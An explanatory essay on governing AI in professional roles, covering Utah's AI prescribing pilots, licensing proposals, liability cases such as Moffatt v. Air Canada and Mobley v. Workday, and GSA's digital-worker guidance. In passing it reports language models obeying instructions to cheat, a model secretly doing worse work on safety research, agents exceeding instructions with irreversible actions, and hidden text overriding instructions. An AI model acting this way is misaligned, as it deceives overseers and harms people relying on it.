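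Utah allows Nolla some disagreement with its reviewers. A system that differs from its reviewers in five of 100 cases reaches 95% agreement, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Legion faces a stricter standard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Even so, a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test.

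The rule about hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because few patients will test it. If five of the first 100 applicants have a condition that should stop the process, and the system catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Because the hard stops follow fixed rules, Nolla can partly make up for the small number of real cases by running thousands of invented patients through the software. But excluding pregnant patients works only if they report that they are pregnant, and excluding those with severe acne works only if the system judges severity correctly.

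Sampling in the last stage tracks common errors well but is poor at finding rare ones. If the system issues 10,000 prescriptions and ten are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

### Updates and new patients

All of this evidence concerns one version of the system. If a company changes its model after 500 clean cases and the new version then handles 20 without an error, those 20 alone are consistent with an error rate as high as about 14%. The earlier 500 still count as some evidence if the change was small, which the company has to show.

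Companies have good reasons to make such changes. Doctronic's proposal to the state included feeding clinical outcomes back into training. After physicians found many referrals overcautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might save patients time, but it would also reduce the caution that helped produce the early safety record. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may be able to make significant changes after approval without the same scrutiny.

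The review stages in Doctronic's agreement are based on the number of patients, not the software version. A regulator could require the company to run each new version on stored cases from earlier stages and have a physician examine every decision that changed. This would cost much less than starting again from the first patient. A major change would still require a new period of advance approval, because stored cases can't show how the new version questions a patient.

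Results from one group of patients also may not hold for another. For example, the redness of acne is harder to see on dark skin. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the system treats all ten correctly, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%.

Utah has already corrected a similar weakness in the Doctronic pilot. Originally the company could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two for each of the 192 medicines on the list. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions within that group and the state approves, so a good record on allergy tablets no longer helps the system gain independence with heart medicines.

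### Why a short list of creams helps

Nolla's system may prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, or any other oral medicine. A wrong choice among the permitted treatments will usually irritate the skin or waste a few weeks. Doctronic's list of permitted drugs includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. The state has removed two drugs from it, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

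A restricted list of drugs limits the harm from errors even when nobody knows how often they occur. Suppose the system makes 60 mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions, the highest rate that is still plausible after 500 cases without an error. If one mistake in 100 causes serious harm, fewer than one patient will be seriously harmed on average. If one in ten does, as might happen with riskier drugs, the average rises to six patients. The list also continues to limit harm after the system is updated, provided that ordinary software enforces it and the model can't override it.

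The list gives less protection against a wrong diagnosis, because a patient whose rash isn't acne may still lose weeks on a harmless cream before seeing a doctor.

### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants regulators to go beyond temporary pilots and license medical AI. The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, which suits a program with one measurable task, such as reading a particular scan. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that generative AI is more like a clinician, because one model can interpret test results, adjust doses and advise patients. A licence would set standards for starting practice and require continuing checks. He thinks this approach better suits systems that do many things and keep changing.

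Bressman also compares Utah's pilots to nineteenth-century American medicine, in which patients chose among practitioners with very uneven training. The Flexner Report, a 1910 survey of medical schools, exposed the differences and led to common standards. Bressman sees a resemblance because companies in the pilots propose their own benchmarks and promise to study the results later. Utah's AI office answers that it and the licensing division must approve every benchmark, with advice from outside clinicians.

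The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the system, as it does a doctor, and the FDA would have to approve or clear it, as it does a device. Bressman, who doesn't name the bill, wrote in April 2026 that it was still in committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Tribune Chronicle's *Is AI the right prescription?* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license medical AI, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Adam Meier, Cicero's health policy director, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Those fears may be real, but citing them doesn't rebut the medical board's point that some patients need a new assessment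 before a renewal.

It is also unclear who has the power to decide. States license doctors, and the federal government regulates devices. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control. Bressman thinks it meets the FDA's definition of a device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules for a pilot but not federal ones.

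A licence is useful to a regulator because it can limit the holder to certain tasks, require regular reports, and give a public body the power to suspend the holder. Utah's agreements already do much of this for a year at a time, and a permanent law could apply the same conditions to every company.

The weakness of the idea is that a doctor's licence depends heavily on exams, and Bressman accepts that passing one is no longer "a meaningful benchmark" for an AI system. He proposes tests for the particular risks of these systems, such as invented facts, excessive agreement with the user and unpredictable variation. Those tests would be more like product safety testing than a medical exam.

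Suspending a widely used AI model would also disrupt care for more patients than suspending a doctor, whose patients can usually find another. Everyone who relies on the model would lose the service on the same day, so the regulator may hesitate. But delay is also more dangerous, because a fault in the model can affect all of those patients.

A licensing law would need to define when an updated AI system still counts as the same licence holder. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices by letting makers of AI devices submit a plan that describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. Once the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A state could require such a plan as a condition of a licence, whether or not it treats the system as a kind of doctor.

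### Laws that reserve professional titles for people

Other states have passed laws against presenting AI systems as professionals. A 2025 Oregon law bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI system, from using titles such as "registered nurse". A California law in force since January 2026 forbids companies to use words or design features that imply that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. Bressman notes that Doctronic markets itself as an "AI doctor", a phrase that could create legal problems for a company under the California law.

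When patients hear a protected title such as "registered nurse", they can assume that the person advising them has trained, has passed an exam and answers to a board that hears complaints. None of this is true of a chatbot, however good its advice. The earlier evidence that human-like wording barely changes opinions about AI has little relevance here, because "registered nurse" is a claim about legal status.

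These laws restrict what a company may call its system, and some states also restrict what the system may do. Nevada bars companies from offering AI systems that provide professional mental health care and from describing AI systems as therapists. Illinois prohibits AI systems from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, but lets licensed therapists use them for administrative work. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose to users that they are AI.

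A ban on titles is compatible with a pilot like Utah's. The Nolla system may choose the cream, but the prescription is issued under a physician's name and licence. In the later stages, that physician may not have looked at the case before the patient receives the prescription. Unless the company makes clear that an AI system made the decision, a patient who sees a doctor's name on the label could wrongly conclude that the doctor made it, which is the kind of mistake title laws aim to prevent.

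### The "robot lawyer"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a different approach to DoNotPay, a company that offered subscribers legal documents and help with disputes. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed its service could replace a human lawyer's work. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

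DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's final order, announced in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also forbids the company to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

Oregon's law would apply even to an AI system that outperformed every nurse in the state, because the system would not be a nurse. The FTC's order, by contrast, allows DoNotPay to compare its service with a lawyer once it can prove the comparison. A high average score on legal questions would probably not be enough proof, since clients also rely on lawyers to notice a missed deadline or a fact the client forgot to mention. To support a broad claim, the company would have to test the whole service on the kinds of problems its customers bring, have lawyers handle the same problems,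 and repeat the test when the software changes.

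## Who is held responsible when the AI is wrong

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay when an employee's careless work harms someone, even if the employer chose and trained that employee carefully. The rule applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, which an AI system can't do. An official who thinks of an AI system as an employee may wrongly expect the rule to cover the system's mistakes.

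In Ministry of Housing and Local Government v Sharp (1970), the English Court of Appeal applied the rule to a council clerk. The clerk searched a register of claims on land and carelessly missed one of the ministry's. The council then issued a certificate that left the claim out, and the ministry lost about £1,800. The court held that the clerk owed the ministry a duty of care, and that the council was liable as the clerk's employer.

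Suppose an AI system had done the search and missed the same claim. Software has no legal duty to anyone, so the council would not be liable for its mistake as it would be for an employee's. The ministry would have to show that a person was careless, for example that an official bought the system without testing it.

Replacing a clerk with a more accurate AI system could leave more people without compensation if the council pays only for losses caused by carelessness. Suppose 10,000 searches a year should find a claim. The clerk misses 50, 45 of them through carelessness, so the council compensates 45 people and the other five bear their own losses. The AI system misses ten. If the council tested it properly and checked a sensible sample of its results, nobody was careless, and all ten people may bear their own losses.

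Parliament later solved this problem for land searches. Under the Local Land Charges Act 1975, a buyer who loses money because an official search missed a registered claim can get compensation without proving that anyone was careless, so it doesn't matter whether a clerk or a computer did the search.

### What the law assumes about the worker

In the law of agency, an agent acts for a principal, as when a buyer orders supplies for a company. Both must agree to the arrangement, and the agent acts under the principal's control, according to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law that Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*. The principal must then honour contracts that the agent had authority to make, as well as those the agent had no authority to make if the principal gave the other side good reason to think otherwise.

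Vicarious liability and agency law both assume that the worker is a person with certain characteristics:

| What the law assumes | Human worker | AI system | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Can agree to act for someone, and others can sue them | Can do neither | The victim has to find a person or organisation to sue |
| Assets | Has wages, savings or insurance | Owns nothing | A judgment against the system would pay nothing |
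| Duties | Must take care, be loyal and obey lawful instructions | Has instructions and training, but no legal duties | There is no breach for an employer to answer for |
| Sensitivity to discipline | Can lose pay, a job or a licence | Has nothing to lose | A penalty works only on people who can change the system or stop using it |

An AI system's lack of duties is a bigger problem than its lack of assets. Employees often can't afford to pay for the harm they cause either, which is one reason the law makes employers pay. But without a breach of duty, the employer isn't liable.

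Legislators could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with companies. But unless the systems also held money or insurance, victims could sue them without being able to collect damages, and the companies behind the systems might argue that the systems were liable instead.

The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program can't be a legal agent. Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus among lawyers, but points out that the Restatement limits it with the words "at present".

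### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While booking flights, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

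In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission.

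People often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), repeats a BBC report that makes this mistake.

Comparing the chatbot with an employee would not have helped Air Canada, because companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers. Rivers instead compared it with a web page, writing that it was still just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

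Comparing a chatbot with an employee could change the outcome of a later case. Rivers found Air Canada liable for its own failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Under that rule, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly might escape liability. But if an employee had carelessly given the same answer, the employer would have been liable even if it had trained and supervised the employee well.

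Moffatt's case is a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind the courts. An employee represented the airline, which gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's site, calls the decision an incremental step, since earlier law had dealt with tools that people programmed in advance.

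### Workday and the rejected applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, and Workday replied that the federal laws against job discrimination don't cover a software vendor.

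Those laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional part of their role to it, such as rejecting applicants. Her reasoning treats Workday, not its software, as the agent. Workday is a legal person with money and a reason to change its product, so her approach avoids the gaps in the table.

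At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Lin concluded that if the vendor was not liable either, it seemed that nobody would be.

Lin compared the software with "a live human being who is sitting in an office" and reading applications. She held that the law depends on which function the employer has delegated, not on whether a person or a machine carries it out. Her analogy is careful because it assumes only that the software decides for an employer which applicants to reject, which a program can do without having a person's motives or duties.

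She also explained that the comparison does not apply to software that takes no part in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent.

Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, but let him argue that the software had an unlawful effect on older, Black and disabled applicants.

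In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case allowed people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that Workday's software treats signs such as employment gaps as evidence of disability, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

Workday now wants to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November, which Judge Lin will consider on 9 March 2027. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each of its more than 11,500 customers chooses which features to use and how to set them up, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court would have to decide separately for each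 job whether Workday was the employer's agent.

That argument follows from Lin's test, which depends on what the employer delegated. One employer may have let the software reject people automatically while another ignored its scores. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The court has not ruled on any of this. Even if Workday proves to be an agent, employers that use its software can still be liable, so a public body that buys such a tool doesn't transfer its liability to the vendor.

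### Laws against blaming the AI

Some American states have passed laws to stop defendants from blaming the AI. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. According to the Senate committee's analysis, no defendant was known to have succeeded with that argument, so the law was a precaution.

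The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was at fault.

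AB 316 therefore removes an excuse but does not fill the gap that vicarious liability leaves. If a similar law had applied to the land search, the council could not have argued that the system acted on its own, but could still have shown that it had tested the system well. The ministry would still have had to prove that someone was careless.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that an AI agent's unpredictability should not help a defendant much, because the legal test is generally whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In published incidents, AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so an organisation that uses one should expect harm of that kind. On this view, a victim can often prove carelessness if the organisation set no limits on the agent. Blycha and colleagues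 also promote their own system for registering AI agents, so they have an interest in describing the present law as inadequate.

Utah has several narrower laws. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by showing that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256* (2026) applies the same rule to libel and slander. In criminal law, a person who intentionally prompts an AI system to commit an offence may be guilty, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 76-2-107* (2024). This resembles an older rule about people who use an unwitting human to commit an offence. For example, someone who sends poison by a courier who doesn't know what the parcel contains is as guilty as if they had delivered it themselves, and the courier is innocent.

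*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 in "The strongest AI bills yet". Unlike an employer's liability, which falls on whoever gives the worker tasks, this liability would fall on the company that built the model. That makes sense if the fault lies in the model, which the user can't repair, but less sense if the user gave an AI agent access to a bank account it didn't need. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

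### Should the law treat AI as an employee?

Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, both law professors, would extend the employer's rule to AI. In a 2020 article, Lior compares AI systems with products, animals and other possible models, and concludes that the best model is a human agent. Whoever uses the system would then be liable for its accidents even if they had not been careless. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee. Diamantis worries that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

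Their approach would give the ministry in the land search case someone to sue. But a court would still need to know what counts as a careless mistake by a program that has no duty and no state of mind.

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so courts should hold the people and organisations behind a system to objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care. They also argue that using an AI system instead of a person should not reduce the care anyone owes.

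Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already cover certain conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Legislators can use this comparison without deciding whether a model can intend anything.

If courts set an objective standard by asking what a reasonable clerk would have done, they may judge AI errors by what people find easy. They might then treat misreading a date on a scanned form as careless, though even a good system sometimes does it, and excuse missing one clause in 10,000 pages, which software should find. A better test might be how well the organisation chose, tested and limited the system for that task, compared with the available alternatives.

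Other scholars use agency law without applying it directly to AI. Kolt treats it as an "analytic lens" for identifying old problems in new systems, such as an AI agent that has information its user lacks, interprets an instruction too broadly or passes work on to other agents. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online, one question from agency law is which methods the instruction permits. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, and people may be unable to monitor an agent that acts very fast or in surprising ways.

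Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic because they regard AI agents as "fundamentally software". They use agency law to identify harms, then look for technical ways to prevent them. An AI agent usually reaches a shop or a bank through a software interface, which can block its actions. A council could, for example, set its purchasing system to reject any order above £500, however the agent interpreted its instructions. This works better than the threat of dismissal, which a human buyer might ignore. But it doesn't determine who pays if the limit fails, or if the agent places 100 foolish orders of £499.

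Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks agency law fails where people most need it. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), in a passage Kolt quotes, he notes that principals are not liable when agents exceed their actual or apparent authority. Suppose a council's purchasing clerk may spend £500 but orders £50,000 of furniture. If the supplier had no good reason to think the clerk had authority, the council can refuse to pay, and the supplier may be able to sue the clerk. If an AI agent placed the order and the law treated it like a human agent, the council could still refuse to pay, but the supplier would have no clerk to sue. The further the system had strayed from its instructions, the stronger the council's grounds for refusing would be.

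The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White draw nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Kolt, they suggest that the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as systems become more autonomous, since discretion distinguishes an agent from a tool. Chesterman's objection is most convincing for contracts. For injuries and other civil wrongs, employers are often liable even when an employee disobeyed instructions, as long as the employee was doing the job at the time. Unlike a rule modelled on an agent's authority, a rule modelled on this vicarious liability would therefore cover much of the misbehaviour that worries Chesterman.

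### Whether AI refuses dishonest instructions

Employers' liability protects victims, and so can the employees themselves. An employee may refuse a dishonest instruction, partly because they would also be liable for carrying it out. An official might expect an AI system to refuse in the same way.

Köbis and colleagues tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate a task to a machine, in a series of experiments published in Nature in 2025. In the main task, people reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. When they could set it a goal between accuracy and profit, without telling it to lie, fewer than one in six were honest.

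The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language and gave those instructions to human agents and language models. When told to cheat fully, most human agents refused, while the models usually obeyed. Warnings in the prompt reduced the cheating and worked best when they specifically forbade cheating in that task, but usually didn't eliminate it.

The language models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so their rates of obedience are weak evidence about current products. Newer models may refuse more often, but not always openly. Users of the OpenAI model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it had no chance to respond to an objection. An employee who refuses openly at least alerts the supervisor to a problem.

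The behaviour of the people who instruct AI systems may change less over time than the behaviour of the models. A manager who would never tell a clerk to falsify a report might tell an AI system to "maximise approvals" and not ask how. A public body can reduce that risk by keeping a record of the instructions it gives its systems, so that an auditor can see what staff asked for.

### Blaming the nearest person

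If the law can't punish an AI system, people may blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator who had little control over an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers.

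One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that the automation helped cause those mistakes, because it had left the pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that height and then returned control to them in an emergency.

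In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

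This supports Elish's argument about criminal blame, but Uber also reached a financial settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Victims often bring civil claims against someone other than the person closest to the error, because they want a defendant who can pay. Moffatt, for example, sued an airline, and Mobley sued a software company.

Experiments on public opinion also give Elish only partial support. In a study published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2020, Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. People therefore don't always blame the human, but an operator's mistake can draw attention away from the machine's.

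Sometimes the person who acts on an AI's output deserves the blame for its errors. The lawyers whom courts sanctioned for citing cases invented by AI had time to look up the cases and could have removed them from the brief. But a caseworker who must approve 120 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has only four minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the caseworker can do only 32 a day. A manager who sets a target of 120 and tells staff that they are "ultimately responsible" for the results is blaming them for errors they don't have time to find.

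In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept that lawmakers may want a person in an automated process partly so that somebody is accountable. They argue that lawmakers should decide what that person's role is and provide what it requires. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the physician named on a prescription may not have seen the case. If the prescription harms the patient, that physician is the obvious person to blame, although the company designed the system and the state decided how many prescriptions a physician would check.

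## Buying and managing AI as if it were staff

A public body has to decide what an AI agent may do long before anyone sues over what it does. Officials often start from government guidance, and several public bodies now describe "agentic AI", a general name for AI agents and the systems built from them. Some of these descriptions would also fit an employee who thinks about the work.

### Official definitions of agentic AI

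Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare 11 definitions, most of them from governments and regulators, with developers' accounts of how their agents work. They argue that officials often credit the software with human thought, when in fact it predicts text that other programs then turn into actions. Five of the examples they quote are:

| Public body | Words quoted | What the software does |
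|---|---|---|
| European Commission | "make judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs" | Generates text that may compare options |
| New South Wales | "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously" | Generates commands, and may add stored notes to later prompts |
| New Zealand | "designing its workflow and using available tools" | Generates steps, which other software carries out |
| UK Information Commissioner | "mimicking some types of reasoning and planning" | Generates text that resembles reasoning |
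| European Data Protection Supervisor | "autonomously determine new uses for personal data" | Can use any data its account can open, including for a purpose nobody approved |

Osmond and Jego object most strongly to the last example, which they say treats AI as "a sentient employee capable of reconsidering its own mandate". They want regulators to look instead at what the developer has allowed the system to do, such as which databases it can open and which steps a person must confirm. An auditor can inspect those settings, but not a program's "judgement".

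The regulators can reasonably defend their use of human verbs. A data protection authority cares whether an agent uses someone's medical file for a purpose the patient never agreed to, and its warning is useful whether or not the software deliberated first. Human verbs are also hard to avoid. Even Osmond and Jego's proposed definition describes a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". A definition tied to today's software design might soon become outdated, and a supplier could avoid it by changing the design.

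Some of their criticisms are also unfair. They quote, from a law firm's summary, the UK commissioner's warning about an agent's purposes "being too wide", and reply that an agent can't widen its own purpose. But the warning makes more sense as advice to the organisation that sets the purpose. They also write that the developer's instructions strictly limit an agent, but hidden text in a document can lead a model to ignore them. Permissions set a much firmer limit, because the surrounding software can refuse a command whatever the model generates.

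Osmond and Jego are more convincing about learning. The New South Wales government describes an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning", but ordinary use does not change a model's weights. They go too far, though, when they conclude that such a system has not changed at all. If an agent stores a note that one supplier's invoices need no second check, it may handle every later invoice from that supplier differently. A buyer therefore has to track the stored notes as well as the model version.

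The definitions also differ on how many agents a system must have to count as "agentic AI". The European Commission's report and the data protection supervisor use the term only for several agents working together, while New Zealand's definition includes a single agent. A lone agent that can make payments from a council's bank account would fall outside the first two definitions, although it could do more damage than ten agents that only exchange messages.

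### Permissions and approvals in Singapore

Osmond and Jego claim that human vocabulary leads regulators to control the wrong things. They assess Singapore's general AI framework from 2020 but not the agentic AI framework that its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched on 22 January 2026, which is a useful test of their claim. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes agents as systems that can "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions", which is the language Osmond and Jego criticise.

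Yet the controls are mostly the kind they recommend. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. In practice, an organisation restricts the agent's access to tools and data and decides which actions need a person's approval.

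Employers may give a junior buyer a spending limit and require a manager's signature for anything above it. A spending limit also works well for AI, such as a £500 cap on a council's purchasing system. Requiring a signature works less well, because an AI agent could send a manager far more requests than a junior buyer would. An organisation using this rule should base the threshold on how many requests a manager can properly examine.

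Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do. The authority updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Accounts and sponsors for "digital workers"

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides federal agencies with offices, technology and purchasing services, borrows more directly from staff management. Its *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, last revised in April 2025) defines a "digital worker" as software that performs a task much as a human user would and uses AI or makes decisions autonomously. The playbook covers access to computer systems, and GSA states that its advice is not official policy.

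GSA recommends that agencies vet a digital worker before granting it access, as they would a person, and give it its own account. If an agency's staff database requires a first and last name, GSA suggests using the department as the first name and "DW" plus a number as the last. The third digital worker in the finance office might be named "CFO DW3".

Giving software its own account works well. If an agent and five employees share a login, an auditor can't tell which of them changed a payment, and the agency can't block the agent without blocking the employees too. GSA warned in *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021) that agencies were giving digital workers system or group accounts with excessive privileges. It advises giving each digital worker only the access it needs and reviewing that access regularly.

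Other staff records don't fit digital workers. An employee's record may include a desk location, which a program doesn't have, and it lacks a field for the "custodian" a program needs. The custodian manages the digital worker from day to day and tracks its inputs and outputs. A sponsor, who ranks above the custodian and must be a federal employee, is responsible for the digital worker's compliance with the rules. The sponsor resembles a line manager but can't share this responsibility with the digital worker, which has no duties of its own.

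Naming a responsible person may also improve the checking. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But a sponsor who only signs a form once a year does not have that kind of accountability. The custodian comes closer if the agency judges the custodian by how many errors get through.

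GSA's method for deciding how much oversight a digital worker needs owes little to staff management. An agency adds up points for six features of the system. Suppose an agency uses AI to sort letters from benefit claimants:

| Feature | Staff watch it and approve its actions | It runs alone and acts without review |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision while it runs | 0 | 10 |
| Personal data | 55 | 55 |
| Internal network only | 5 | 5 |
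| Effect on routine internal work | 5 | 5 |
| Standard user account | 10 | 10 |
| Acting on its own conclusions | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 (high) | 95 (critical) |

At the critical level, GSA suggests a sponsor as senior as the agency's chief information officer, who must reconfirm responsibility every six months instead of every year. Autonomy accounts for at most 20 of the 250 possible points, while the type of data and the effect of the output can each add up to 90. Under GSA's scoring, a good record does not lower the score, though an official who compared the system with a trusted clerk might be tempted to lower it after a good year.

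The performance targets are less convincing. GSA aims for fewer than 2% of operations to fail, but if an agent pays the wrong person, the operation may still count as a success because the payment went through. GSA also aims for custodians to spend less than five hours a week managing each digital worker. If checking one letter takes two minutes, a custodian who did nothing else in those five hours could check 150 letters, which is 1.5% of the total for a system that sorts 10,000 a week.

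GSA also recommends reviewing the code at the start and after changes. That suits older office automation, which follows written rules. But a code review would miss a supplier's change to a language model, so the agency also has to repeat its tests on real tasks.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of a woman in traditional dress, as a cabinet member who would oversee public procurement. Tirana Times (2025) reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people find public services on the government's website.

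Diella's title of minister had little legal effect. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". Under Albania's constitution, ministers must be natural persons. Diella's video speech to parliament a few days later described the system as not human but "constitutional".

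In February 2026 an Albanian IT expert said there was no public evidence that Diella, the country's virtual minister, had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). By then the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government, saying she had licensed her face and voice for a website's assistant, not for a minister. The government rejected her claim.

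Diella's role in procurement is still mostly a plan. The government introduced a new centralised purchasing system in November 2026, with a video message from Diella on 17 November, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces Rama's speech, in which he said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was "preparing" to help with every stage. The agency's summary adds that people will continue to make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni".

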